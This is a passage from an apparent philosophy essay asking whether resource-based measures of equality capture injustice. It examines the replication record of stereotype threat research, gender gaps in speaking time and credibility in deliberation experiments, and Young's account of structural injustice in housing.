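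Defenders of the theory reply that SAT scores may already reflect the damage from stereotype threat. Steven Spencer, who worked with Steele on the early experiments, argues this in a comment on *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. Murphy, a psychologist whom Steele supervised, wrote that piece to defend the research. Steele noticed in 1992 that Black students later earn lower grades than white students with the same earlier scores. In 2009 Spencer and Gregory Walton pooled experiments and school programmes meant to reduce the threat. They found Steele's pattern where the threat was high, but where it was low, Black students did better than white students with the same earlier scores. If that is right, earlier tests understate what Black students can do, and the SAT is not a neutral baseline. However, this reply depends on the quality of the pooled experiments,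 and many of the early ones were small.

### Larger tests

Psychologists usually report the size of such an effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, a *d* of 0.5 means the group averages differ by 50 points.

Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2019) report in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* that several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had put the average effect of stereotype threat at between 0.24 and 0.48. They also report an estimate of 0.22 from an analysis of experiments on schoolgirls. Such averages can overstate the effect, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. In *Stereotype threat and differential item functioning*, Flore found signs of this bias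 among the school studies.

Flore and colleagues then ran their own experiment, designed to give the effect a good chance of appearing. They chose classes of average to high achievers, kept boys and girls in the same room and told pupils that wrong answers would cost them marks, because earlier researchers had found larger effects under such conditions. Every pupil got a sealed envelope with a 20-question maths test and an introduction. Some pupils read that boys and girls had not performed equally well on this test four years earlier, and the others read that they had. The threatening version did not mention who had done better, so girls had to think of the stereotype themselves.

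The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They calculated that they needed 278 girls to detect an effect of 0.30. But classmates resemble one another, so each pupil adds less information than an independently chosen child would. Assuming 25 pupils to a class and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates, they multiplied 278 by 1 + 0.1 × 24 = 3.4 and set a target of 946 girls.

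Their final sample was 2,064 pupils, most aged 13 or 14, from 21 schools. They found no effect of the threatening version on the girls' scores. They also found no effect that depended on how much a girl cared about maths, how important being a girl was to her, how anxious maths made her, or how hard the questions were. According to the theory, these conditions determine who suffers most.

The study has weaknesses. Five out of six of the schools the researchers first approached declined to take part, so they had to use whichever schools agreed. In a pilot with 76 pupils, about a quarter answered wrongly when asked whether boys and girls had performed equally on the test before, so some pupils may not have taken in the sentence meant to trigger stereotype threat. Flore and colleagues also limit their conclusion to maths and to Dutch pupils of this age.

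In *Knowing Is Half the Battle* (2005), Johns, Schmader and Martens gave men and women difficult maths problems. The women did worse than the men when the researchers presented the problems as a maths test, but not when they presented them as a problem-solving task. *Registered Replication Report* combines eight repetitions of that experiment from several laboratories, with 1,502 participants. On a scale with a standard deviation of 100 points, stereotype threat lowered women's scores by 82 points in the original study, which included 45 women, and by less than one point in the repetitions, which included 822.

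The original study's 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from a loss of 18 points to a loss of 145. The interval for the repetitions ran from a loss of 15 to a gain of 14, so the two do not overlap. The women in the repetitions scored 37 points below the men, but the researchers could not attribute any of that gap to the threat.

Evidence about Black students, the group Steele first wrote about, is less complete. Alston, Darity and colleagues used the design of earlier experiments to run their own at a historically Black university. They varied whether students were reminded of the stereotype and whether a Black woman or a white man ran the session. Neither made a significant difference to the scores. The result may not carry over to a mostly white campus like Stanford, because Black students perhaps have the least reason to expect others to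 doubt their ability at a historically Black university.

In the last of their 1995 experiments, Steele and Aronson found that bringing the stereotype to mind could lower Black students' scores even on a test that did not claim to measure ability. Lawrence Stricker and William Ward studied the question in real exams. They asked some candidates about their gender or ethnicity before the test and did not ask others beforehand, according to *Hidden Figures* (2017), a post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research. Flore and colleagues list this work among the experiments that found no significant effect. Other researchers rarely mention it, and according to the blog post, the main article had been cited 52 times.

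Dolan's *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* (2019), a news report on a University of Minnesota study, reports effects that "range from negligible to small". The researchers pooled 212 laboratory experiments and gave special attention to those with conditions like a real exam's. Murphy describes a newer meta-analysis, accepted for publication, that apparently shows the effect on women's maths scores fading over the years while the effect on Black students persists. She suggests that stereotypes about women and maths have weakened, partly because of research on stereotype threat. If so, the early experiments and the later failures to find an effect could both be accurate for their time. The same fading would appear, though, if the early results were flukes that better methods gradually weeded out. The persistent effect on Black students counts against this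 second explanation, unless studies of them have improved more slowly.

A study that could settle much of this has been under way for years. Forscher, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Stereotype Threat in Black College Students Across Many Operationalizations*, proposed to test Black students using many ways of inducing the threat, so that nobody could blame a null result on one badly chosen instruction. They published the protocol in October 2020. Murphy, a co-author, has since written that perhaps the largest test of Black students' performance is still in progress.

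### What survives without lower scores

The large studies make it unlikely that stereotype threat explains much of why girls score lower than boys in maths, but they leave the question open for Black students. A small effect could still matter, because the value of an exam result depends on how other students score. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores more than one standard deviation above the average, which is about 159 candidates in 1,000. If the threat lowered a group's scores by 0.15 standard deviations, the largest loss within the confidence interval of the eight repetitions, about 125 in 1,000 of that group would get in, roughly a fifth fewer. But the central estimate from those repetitions is almost exactly zero, so an argument that relies on the edge of the interval is weak.

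The same-shares argument doesn't depend on psychology, since Fraser's banker or the clients who doubt Maya can serve as its example. But critics of resource metrics also want to say that such injustices are common and serious. Stereotype threat seemed to give them a measured effect in real schools, though they can no longer rely on it, at least for girls and maths.

Murphy separates the threat from its effects. She says that people do worry about being judged through a stereotype, but that this worry lowers scores only when it is active, the test matters for their future or identity, and the test is hard enough to challenge them. She thinks many failed replications did not meet these conditions. That may be true of some, but no student's future depended on the original laboratory experiments either, so low stakes cannot easily explain why the effect appeared in them and not in the replications.

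One reader objected in the comments that Steele and Aronson had defined the threat by its effect on behaviour, and that Murphy was giving an old name to a new phenomenon. But the definition the reader quotes is about being "at risk of confirming" a stereotype, and a person can be at risk without confirming it, so Murphy has a fair case on the wording. Spencer adds that Steele's 1992 essay dealt with grades and dropping out, before anyone on the team had thought about test scores. Still, test scores made the theory famous, and people who cited it to explain unequal results cannot defend that explanation by showing only that students worry.

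Murphy also reports a study she co-authored, which tested a new measure of such worries in nine samples with more than 8,500 participants. People reported them across gender, race, age, weight, religion, political orientation and other identities, and she concludes that the experience is "nearly universal". This strengthens the claim that the worry exists but makes it harder to call the worry an injustice. White students who fear seeming racist have it too, and few people would say that they suffer an injustice like that of a Black student whose teachers doubt her intelligence.

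Goguen (2016), in *Stereotype threat, epistemic agency, and self-identity*, accepts that stereotype threat may be a universal human experience but argues that it can harm members of socially subordinated groups more deeply, because the stereotypes about them also undermine their moral status. Goguen describes pressure on a person's sense of who she is and damage to her epistemic agency, meaning her capacity to form beliefs and act as a knower. Goguen classes the damage to epistemic agency as an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower.

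A girl and a boy have had the same schooling, and both get 14 out of 20 in a maths test. She spent the test fighting the thought that a mistake would count against all girls, while he thought about the questions. A resource metric ranks them equally, and so does a metric of exam results. On an easy test, her extra effort might even earn her 16, and a metric of results would then rank her above him. She is like the women in Maya's firm who got an equal hearing only by talking for longer. The difference in burden may be unjust even if it never shows in test scores.

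Evidence for these wider effects needs the same caution as evidence about scores. Goguen takes many of the examples from a 2002 review by Steele, Spencer and Aronson. In one, women who had watched television commercials with stereotyped female characters reported less interest in quantitative degrees. That finding comes from the same research tradition as the score effects that later failed to replicate. Goguen also observes that most research has focused on performance, which is far easier to measure than changes in interests or identity.

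Stereotype threat illustrates Fraser's warning that a claim of justice fails if it depends on a false psychological theory. Someone who calls a maths classroom unjust because stereotype threat lowers girls' marks has to show that it does lower them, and the best evidence is against this. A critic who instead objects that the teacher calls on boys first, or sets girls easier work, needs only to show that this happens.

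### Accepting the stereotype

Barandalla (2026), in *Stereotype Threat and Alienation*, sets aside lower scores and other consequences and looks for a wrong in the experience of stereotype threat itself. Her example is a society that divides people into Marchers, who were born in March, and everyone else. People think of Marchers as weak thinkers who break down under mental strain. A Marcher is about to give an important lecture. Most of the listeners are non-Marchers, as are most of the people in the portraits on the walls. The lecturer starts to wonder whether the stereotype is true, and her heart beats faster.

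The lecturer may recover and lecture well, or struggle throughout without being sure whether she can do it. Barandalla is interested in a third outcome, in which the lecturer comes to accept that she cannot do it because she is a Marcher. Barandalla calls this succumbing to stereotype threat, and thinks that the threat pushes people towards it. Anxiety disrupts the lecturer's thinking, and the stereotype predicts disrupted thinking, so the threat keeps producing evidence for the stereotype.

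Barandalla finds that the standard accounts of good belief explain badly what has gone wrong here, because they imply either that the lecturer, who is the victim, is at fault or that nothing wrong has happened. If the basic rule is to believe what is true, she has broken it and is at fault. If the rule is to believe what one's evidence supports, she has done nothing wrong, because all the evidence she can see points to her conclusion. If good belief is a matter of intellectual virtues such as fairness and humility, she must have had too little of them and is again at fault.

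Barandalla instead draws on the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that only the person herself has the authority to decide what she does and believes. A person uses that authority well when she forms a coherent picture of the world. The lecturer has absorbed the stereotype since childhood from parents, teachers and customs, so it fits the rest of her picture. By using her authority properly, she concludes that she is unfit to have it. She cannot simply drop this conclusion, because doing so would rely on the judgement she now distrusts.

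This is what Barandalla means by *alienation*, a term she takes from Karl Marx, who used it for people whose own activity turns against them. Barandalla places the direct blame on the lecturer's surroundings. The lecturer is part of those surroundings and helps maintain the stereotype, for example by dressing and behaving as people expect of Marchers. But everyone else in the society helps maintain it too, and the lecturer would lose friends, family and community if she refused.

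The loop is hardest to escape when the stereotype is about thinking in general. A girl who comes to believe that girls are bad at maths can still trust her judgement about history and most other things, including whether that belief is true. Barandalla restricts the argument to stereotypes that a group is simple or stupid. The racial stereotype Steele described fits that restriction better than the one about girls and maths does. Even then, a person could think herself a poor reasoner and believe, without contradiction, that she has got this one thing right. Psychologists would have to establish how many people come to believe such stereotypes, but Goguen's point that people can feel the threat without believing the stereotype suggests that many do not.

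Where it does happen, a list of the lecturer's resources would not show it, because she has the same post, salary and library as her colleagues. A larger share would not obviously cure it either, since she would have to rely on the judgment she now distrusts to decide how to use the extra resources. Relational egalitarians usually look at how people relate to one another, and Barandalla adds how a person relates to herself.

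Fraser's worry about blaming the victim applies here too. Barandalla partly answers it by spreading the blame over the whole community, but the lecturer still bears a little of it. On Fraser's account, the Marchers' society would already be unjust before the lecturer had any doubts.

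## Unequal standing in discussion

Barandalla's lecturer doubts herself, but listeners who doubted her would hold her back even if she were confident. They would do so most directly in a discussion, where nobody succeeds unless other people respond. Suppose Maya and Tom both join a council committee that has to recommend a route for a new bypass. Every member has one vote, the same papers, the same right to speak and the same two hours. Members can still differ in whether they attend, how long they talk, how others react as they talk, whether others believe them, and whether anyone uses what they said.

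These differences are a particular problem for deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should settle public questions by giving one another reasons, and that decisions owe part of their authority to this discussion. Its theorists usually ask for equality in the discussion as well as in the vote. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that they had underestimated what this takes. Some citizens lack the education, money or free time to take part, and a society could in principle supply these. But Sanders thought that even if everyone learned to give reasons well, some people's reasons would still count for less, because listeners have prejudices about whose arguments deserve attention and often do not notice them. The ignored speakers lack what she called epistemological authority, the capacity to get others to acknowledge one's arguments.

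### Coming in and speaking up

In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished two kinds of exclusion. External exclusion keeps people out of the discussion, as when a few insiders settle the matter beforehand. Internal exclusion happens to people who are present, when others dismiss what they say or find their way of saying it silly. An equal right to attend removes only the crudest form of external exclusion. Deveaux, who writes on deliberation and power, adds that subordination in private life easily carries over into political discussion. A woman who has spent years deferring to her husband at home may leave the bypass meeting to him, or go and let him speak for both of them.

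Young also argued that the usual norms of good discussion favour speech that is assertive, unemotional and orderly, and that moves from general premises to a conclusion. Educated white men have had the most practice at speaking this way. People who speak hesitantly, show anger or make their point through a story may have equally good grounds and still seem to have no argument. Scudder (2015) groups Young with Sanders as critics who hold that admitting only rational argument favours those already in power. Young wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as contributions alongside argument. Sanders suggested that citizens should give testimony about their own lives without having to frame it as a case for the common good.

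This argument comes close to a stereotype of its own, since many women and working-class people argue in the approved manner and many professors do not. Research on conversation supports a more modest version. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) note that differences in speech between individual men and women are often small compared with the variation within each sex, but that a group's make-up or institutions can make them large. Their experiment shows how this can happen.

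### Who takes the floor

Between 2007 and 2009, researchers recruited 470 students and other residents in two American towns and put them into 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned how many women each group had, from none to five, and whether it would decide by majority or unanimity. Each group had to agree on a rule for sharing the money its members would earn from a task they had not yet been told about, which was correcting spelling errors. They could let everyone keep what they earned, guarantee a minimum income, split everything equally or adopt some other principle, and they were asked to choose the most just one for society at large as well as for themselves. All members had the same information and voted by secret ballot. The discussions lasted 25 minutes on average, and each person had a separate microphone so that the researchers could time their speech to the second.

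If all five spoke equally, each would take 20 per cent of the time. The mixed groups divided it as follows.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

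A lone woman in a group that decided by majority therefore spoke for about three and a quarter minutes in a 25-minute discussion, while each of the four men spoke for nearly five and a half. Under unanimity the gap was much smaller and not statistically significant. Karpowitz and colleagues had predicted this because they thought majority rule signals that some members' views can go unheard, whereas unanimous rule makes every vote decisive and so leads members to expect that everyone will speak.

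But a unanimity rule protects whoever is in the minority, men included. When groups had to decide unanimously, a lone man among four women took 28.9 per cent of the speaking time, over one and a half times as much as each woman. When such groups decided by majority, the women each spoke slightly more than the man.

The researchers considered whether women spoke less for innocent reasons, either because they held different views about redistribution or because someone else had already made their point. Neither a person's egalitarianism nor her agreement with the group's initial majority made a significant difference, and neither explanation would account for a gap that opens or closes depending on the voting rule.

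The results do not fully fit the theory. Women still spoke much less than men in majority-rule groups with three women, where the researchers expected the gap to shrink, though they acknowledge that this may be noise. Each cell of the table covers only six to ten groups, and the researchers tested only for a male advantage. All the participants were non-Hispanic white people, because studying race as well would have required many more groups. The researchers also assigned participants to groups of strangers, so the experiment cannot show who would have chosen not to attend.

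Even so, the experiment comes closer to the philosophers' case of equal shares than most evidence does. Members of every group had equal votes, information and speaking rights. Unanimity also gave each member a veto, which a resourcist might count as a further resource. But the veto was equal too, and under it a lone woman had nearly equal speaking time, while groups of four women and one man had the largest gap in the experiment. No one could have predicted this difference from the members' formal powers alone.

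### Interruptions

How long someone speaks depends partly on what others do while they are speaking. Some interruptions help a speaker along ("yes, exactly"), while others contradict her or take the floor from her, so counting interruptions alone is a poor way to measure respect. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant went back to the recordings and separated supportive interruptions from hostile ones. Women who spoke in majority-rule groups with few women got less support and more hostility than those in groups with many women.

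This helps explain the speaking times. A woman who meets a small rebuff each time she talks has a reason to talk less, even if no individual man meant to silence her. It also explains why a rule such as "everyone may speak" protects so little, since the rule is satisfied once she speaks, however others respond.

### Whose word counts

Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Epistemic Injustice*, calls it *testimonial injustice* when a listener believes a speaker less than he should because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury disbelieves an innocent Black man whose evidence is plainly credible. A client who distrusts Maya because she is a woman does her a testimonial injustice, but one who distrusts her because he has confused her with a surveyor who once gave him a wrong boundary has only made an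 error.

For Fricker, the central harm is the insult of being treated as less than a full knower. As a result, the speaker may also lose a case or a promotion, and after enough disbelief she may lose confidence in what she knows or stop sharing it. Maya's silence in meetings is an example of this last harm. An onlooker might take it as a sign that she has little to say, which would give the next listener another reason to discount her.

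Karpowitz and colleagues also have some evidence on who gets credit. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person. A lone woman in a majority-rule group never received the most votes. When women were outnumbered, a woman came first or tied for first in 13 per cent of majority-rule groups and 25 per cent of unanimous-rule groups. When women were the majority, the figures were 73 and 53 per cent.

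The researchers estimate that the gap in speaking time accounts for 59 per cent of the joint effect of the voting rule and the number of women on the gap in influence. But they did not randomly assign speaking time, and a group may give more time to people it already respects, so the figure is only a rough guide to cause.

The published model implies that a woman would get about 16 per cent fewer influence votes than a man with the same share of the speaking time, the same confidence in speaking and an equally close match with the group's final decision. The margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be zero. The experiment, in which strangers discussed a question on which nobody was an expert, gives strong evidence that men and women spoke unequal amounts, but only weak evidence that women got less credit for the same amount of talk.

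A later field experiment found a clearer sign of it. In *Strength in Numbers* (2020), Olga Stoddard, Karpowitz and Jessica Preece randomly assigned students in a leading American undergraduate accounting programme to teams for a whole semester. Some teams had one woman, and others had a majority of women. Teammates saw the lone women as less influential than women on the other teams and were less likely to choose them to represent the group. The lone women spoke slightly less in discussions and got less credit when they did speak. All the students took the same course with the same assignments, and they had months to find out how good each teammate was.

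### Whose points the group takes up

A group can believe what a speaker says and still not take it into account. The bypass committee may accept Maya's statement that the northern route floods, record it in the minutes, and go on comparing the routes by journey time.

One reason a point gets ignored is that nobody else in the group is inclined to take it up. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert (2013) used the same experiment on redistribution to study which topics came up. Women were more likely to raise the needs of children, families and the poor in groups with many women, mainly under majority rule, and men's references shifted in the same direction. Groups where this happened also tended to give the poor more support. So the number of women affected which considerations the group heard before deciding, as well as who did the talking.

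Unequal standing also comes from the ideas people bring to a discussion. According to Pottle, in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, many theorists think discussion treats people as equals when each speaker's influence matches the strength of her reasons. He argues that this is incomplete, because listeners judge that strength with shared concepts, and mass media that lean towards advantaged groups help to form those concepts. Fricker calls the resulting wrong hermeneutical injustice. Her best-known example is sexual harassment before the term existed. A woman who left a job because of it in the 1960s could describe each incident to a patient employer and still fail to convey what kind of thing had happened to her. This can happen even when no listener is prejudiced against the speaker, and better manners would not help much.

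### Bohman's case for capabilities

The American philosopher James Bohman (1997) used facts like these against resource metrics in *Deliberative Democracy and Effective Social Freedom*. He argued that equal opportunity to speak is too weak, since a citizen may have it and never manage to get her concerns discussed. Equal resources are better, but people differ in how well they can turn resources into effective participation, as Sen had said about goods in general. Bohman concluded that equality in discussion must be equality of capability, specifically of effective social freedom, a person's real ability to act with others in public life.

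Bohman described people who fall below the necessary minimum as politically poor. They cannot start a public discussion of their concerns or escape the results of other discussions, because laws and decisions still apply to them. Others then read their silence as agreement. For Bohman, a citizen has reached the minimum when she can get an issue onto the agenda and have others respond to it. This test is stronger than asking whether she may attend, and it focuses on what happens after people speak rather than on the speeches.

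Other democratic theorists of the time focused more on resources. Estlund, in *Political Quality*, cites the political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson, whose essay appeared in the same volume as Bohman's. They called for equal opportunity of access to political influence, including equality in the resources participants may use in deliberation. Equal budgets would help if the richer side of the bypass dispute can hire a traffic consultant, but they would not help Maya if the committee discounted the consultant she hired too.

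Bohman's word "capability" is easily misread to mean that the politically poor lack skills and need lessons in public speaking. Some do. But in the experiment on redistribution, chance decided who ended up as the only woman in a group under majority rule. These women should on average have been as able as the women in other groups, yet they spoke far less because of the situation they were in. The evidence fits a reading in which a capability depends on the speaker and the listeners together, and this reading requires a judgment about which part of a shortfall is the listeners' responsibility. Fraser's objection to locating injustice in the victim's psychology applies fully to a programme that trains women to be more assertive without trying to change the men.

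Another question is whether to measure the ability or its use. Crocker, who combines Sen's approach with deliberative democracy, keeps Sen's distinction between the two. Philosophers who write about political equality disagree over which should be equal.

### Brighouse on political influence

Brighouse, whose work on schools tried to use both metrics, argued in *Egalitarianism and Equal Availability of Political Influence* (1996) that philosophers who debated what egalitarians should equalise had neglected political equality. Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, reports that Brighouse asked readers to imagine a kindly dictatorship that shares material goods equally. Brighouse thought that people there who have less political influence available to them are still treated unequally, in a way that matters morally.

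Brighouse wanted to equalise the opportunity for influence. He imagined Julian, who loves public affairs, and Sandy, who would rather work on his psychic powers. If Julian ends up with more influence because Sandy is not interested, Brighouse saw nothing wrong with that. A year later, in *Political Equality in Justice as Fairness*, he asked what Rawls's guarantee of fair political liberties would require of institutions. He concluded that the state should remove obstacles to voting but leave the apathetic free to abstain.

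On this view, whether someone's silence in a discussion is unjust depends on the reason for it. Maya is like Sandy if she says little because the bypass bores her. But if she is quiet because the others talk over her, less influence was available to her from the start, which is unjust under Brighouse's principle even when rights and incomes are equal. To that extent the principle covers more than a resource metric does. But the institutional demand that Estlund quotes from the 1996 paper is to insulate politics from inequalities of income and wealth, and the discussion groups in the American experiment were already insulated, since no participant could buy anyone's attention.

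The harder difficulty is that people's interest in taking part depends partly on how others treat them. Wodak points out that poverty and neglect can lower people's motivation to vote, so a rule that excuses inequalities due to motivation also excuses the effects of injustice. His main example is Australian electoral law between 1962 and 1983. Citizens in general had a legal duty to enrol and vote, and turnout was around 95 per cent. Parliament gave First Nations citizens the right to vote but exempted them from the duty to enrol, apparently so that they could vote but mostly would not. Wodak argues that this reduced their influence while leaving their opportunity for influence intact, and that it made them less than political equals. He concludes that political equality is equality of influence itself.

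A committee chair could press each man for his opinion and assure the women that they need not feel obliged to say anything. The women would be as free to speak as before. Someone who holds Brighouse's view could reply that the chair has made speaking up easier for the men, so the men and women do have unequal opportunities. That description of the meeting seems right to me, but it leaves rather little difference between opportunity and influence.

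Equal influence is too much to ask of a discussion, though. Estlund observes that unequal influence comes from social connections, good looks and debating skill as well as money, and that nobody regrets the extra influence a person gets by offering good reasons to people who appreciate them. If Tom knows more about drainage than anyone else, the committee should give his view on drainage more weight. The complaint on Maya's behalf is that the committee lets her sex, rather than the quality of what she says, determine how much attention it gives her.

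### Sharing out minutes and belief

A resourcist can answer most of this section's evidence by counting more goods as resources. Speaking time is scarce, measurable and useful for nearly any purpose, and women had less of it in the experiment. Credibility also seems to be a good. If both count as resources, the women's shares were unequal.

The reply is strong for speaking time. A chair can hand out minutes as easily as a paymaster hands out wages, and doing so may take little time from the others. In the groups with one woman and majority rule, each man would have had to give up about half a minute of a 25-minute discussion for her to have an equal share. If instead nobody could speak for longer than she did, the discussion would shrink to about 16 minutes. Estlund's general objection to equal influence is similar. He thinks that more discussion tends to produce better decisions, and that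 some inequality may be worth accepting, even from the point of view of those with less influence, if equality can be achieved only by cutting the total amount of discussion.

People may not use all the speaking time reserved for them, and Karpowitz and colleagues argue that unequal use is a problem even when opportunities to speak are equal. A woman who expects hostile interruptions may leave half of her five minutes unused. The chair can forbid interruptions, but can't forbid listeners from sighing or glancing at their phones.

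Fricker denies that credibility is a matter for distributive justice. Goods raise problems of distribution mainly when they are scarce, and believing one speaker does not leave a listener with less belief for the next. The evidence of a speaker's reliability also already determines how much a listener should believe her. Equal shares of credibility would be a mistake, because they would require listeners to trust an unreliable speaker as much as a reliable one.

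The philosopher José Medina disputes the point about scarcity. He argues that people judge credibility by comparison, so giving one speaker too much can take some away from another. When Maya's clients look to Tom to check her answer, his excess of credibility is hard to separate from her deficit. The influence votes in the experiment were scarce by design, because each member could name only one person. It therefore makes sense to speak of unequal shares of influence, and a metric that included them would have shown the injustice in those groups.

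Something that can be counted in shares cannot always be handed over. The committee can take a minute from Tom and give it to Maya, but it cannot take some of the members' trust in him and give it to her. It could require members to act on her estimates, but a member who obeyed might still think her wrong. Institutions can instead give people outward signs of credibility, such as degrees, job titles and a respectful introduction from the chair. These often lead others to trust the person more, but Maya's clients already discount her degree.

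Young objected more generally to treating such things as goods. As the online magazine Cato Unbound summarises it, talk of distributing power or self-respect makes them look like fixed quantities, when they are features of changing relationships. Whether someone is believed also depends on a changing relationship. If the committee acts on Maya's warning about flooding and the warning proves sound, members have a reason to listen to her next time, but if they ignore it, she gets no chance to be proved right and her record stays thin.

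One way to test whether the committee treats her fairly would be to put the same proposal to similar committees, under her name in some and Tom's in others. If it did worse under her name, the difference would come from how the listeners responded to her, since the proposals would have had equal merit and equal time. Comparing how often the committee adopts her proposals and Tom's would be a weaker test, because his might simply be better.

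## Social structures that keep groups unequal after shares are equalised

Structural injustices grow out of many people's ordinary conduct, and often no particular person can be asked to answer for them. By contrast, if a committee marked down a proposal because it carried Maya's name, it would wrong her, and she could ask its members to explain themselves. Structural injustices can also come back after a government has shared out money equally, so a government could keep correcting the distribution forever without changing whatever produces it.

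### Sandy's search for a flat

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes a fictional woman named Sandy (not Brighouse's would-be psychic of the same name). She is a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping centre. A developer has bought her run-down block in the city and plans to turn it into condominiums. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from work, so she looks for a home nearer her job.

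Most homes near the shopping centre are detached houses, and the few flats are very expensive. The suburban flats she can afford are mostly on the far side of the city. She decides she needs a car and puts her savings into the down payment. The housing subsidy she applies for has a waiting list of about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, where the children will have the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. The landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as most landlords there do. She can't pay it because she has spent her savings on the car, and she faces homelessness.

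Young gives two reasons for calling this an injustice. The first is that Sandy is not at fault, since she holds down a steady job and looks after her children well. Luck egalitarians, whom Anderson criticised, would stop there and say that society should compensate her. Young's second reason is that society causes Sandy's trouble, so it is not sheer bad luck. A city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit housebuilding will predictably have too few decent cheap homes. Nobody in the story mistreats Sandy, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help her.

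But social causes alone don't make a misfortune unjust. When people stopped wearing hats, hatters lost their living through other people's choices, yet few would say that those people had wronged them. Jonathan Wolff therefore separates structural harm from structural injustice, as Browne and McKeown (2024) explain in *What Is Structural Injustice?* To find an injustice, he looks for a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk to a group, and an identifiable reason for thinking the harm unjust. For Young, the reason is that institutions should protect people from domination and give everyone opportunities to develop and use their capacities. Someone who rejects that standard could accept every fact about Sandy and still call her unlucky rather than wronged.

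### How a structure keeps itself going

Young uses *structure* to mean how social positions relate to one another and shape the prospects of the people in them. Sandy is a tenant with little money. The owner of a large block and the head of the planning board hold more powerful positions in the same housing market, although they face constraints too.

People sustain social structures by acting on what they believe about them. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because she shares the common belief that they are more comfortable than the city. Many people act on that belief, so shops and good schools move to the suburbs too, while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money and become less pleasant. This makes the belief true, and demand pushes suburban rents beyond what Sandy can pay. Past decisions also constrain people physically. Sandy has to search for a home around roads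 and railway lines that planners laid out long ago.

Nobody intended the result. A well-paid buyer of a converted flat may know that such purchases help push out poorer tenants, but no one can say that this purchase made Sandy's landlord sell. Young concludes that we cannot assign responsibility here in the usual way, by looking for the person whose act caused the harm. People then tend to treat the outcome as a misfortune they must live with.

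Later theorists disagree about how much weight to put on untraceability. Jude Browne thinks it could be the defining feature of structural injustice. Maeve McKeown thinks that such accounts obscure the part played by powerful people, and she divides structural injustices into pure, avoidable and deliberate ones. In a pure case, nobody foresaw the harm and nobody can remedy it. Sandy's case would be avoidable if the planning board knew that its rules kept cheap flats out of the suburbs and could change them. It would be deliberate if landlords campaigned to keep the rules because scarcity raised their rents. McKeown's division seems more useful for housing, where somebody usually has the power to allow more building.

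### Young on who holds what

A resource metric does register Sandy's disadvantage, unlike that of Fraser's banker. Any household survey would record her low income and lack of savings. Young objects to theories that look only at holdings because of what they leave unexamined. *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (Young, 2011; first published in 1990) challenged the habit of reducing social justice to distributive justice. It started from the concerns of social movements, including who makes decisions, how people can express their culture, and how society divides up its work.

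A defender of Rawls can reply that he never looked only at holdings, because he took the subject of justice to be the *basic structure*, the way a society's main institutions assign rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. Young agrees about the subject, but in *Taking the Basic Structure Seriously* (2006) she draws attention to Rawls's formula that a conception of justice provides a standard for the "distributive aspects" of the basic structure. Tenants in two cities could have the same incomes and floor space, while landlords in the second city could evict whom they pleased. An assessment of the distributive aspects might rate the cities equally, unless it counted the landlords' powers as something distributed. On Young's account, the threat of domination is itself part of what makes the second city worse.

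A grant to cover the deposit would get Sandy into the flat, but it is less clear what grants would do for everyone in her position. Suppose 100 households want to rent in a city with 90 flats, and planning rules stop anyone from building more. Ten households go without, mostly the poorest. If the government now gives all 100 the same income, landlords can raise their rents and ten households still go without, but income no longer determines which ones. They may be those without savings or a car, or those with children a landlord doesn't want.

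This arithmetic illustrates Young's point but is not her own calculation, and it depends on the planning rules. Where builders are free to respond to higher rents, giving tenants more money should lead to more flats. Whether redistribution can remedy a structural injustice therefore depends on the structure, and critics of resource metrics have to show that it fails in the case they are discussing.

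A capability metric also has a gap here. It would record that Sandy lacks the capability to house her family decently, but not what puts her in that position. Mariano Capistrano (2024), in *Between Structure and Agency*, notes that capability scholars have identified this weakness in their own work, and she draws on Young to repair it. She studies the growing of genetically modified corn in the southern Philippines, where small farmers do worse than anyone else involved. She asks what each participant is able to do and how the whole arrangement limits some and enables others.

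### Unger on unchanged institutions

The philosopher Roberto Mangabeira Unger (2013) makes a broader criticism of the modern left in *Deep freedom*, an essay for the journal of the British think tank IPPR. He objects to what he calls shallow equality, meaning equality pursued only as far as existing institutions allow. Under this approach, the government leaves the organisation of the market and the state alone and corrects the results afterwards through taxes, benefits and regulation. He thinks the most influential philosophies of distributive justice, however abstract they look, exist to justify this arrangement, and that their supporters want to humanise a world they have given up trying to remake.

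Deep equality, as Unger calls it, drops the restriction. Its supporters would rebuild institutions in whatever way made people's circumstances equal, which he thinks requires radical limits on selling property and accumulating capital. Unger rejects this too. He associates it with ancient Sparta and with Stalin's collectivisation of farming, and doubts that anyone who could have a larger life would choose it.

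Unlike most critics of resource metrics, Unger denies that equality of circumstance, meaning equal incomes, wealth or living standards, should be the left's central aim. He would replace it with deep freedom, by which he means the empowerment of ordinary people together with continual change in the institutions that make it possible.

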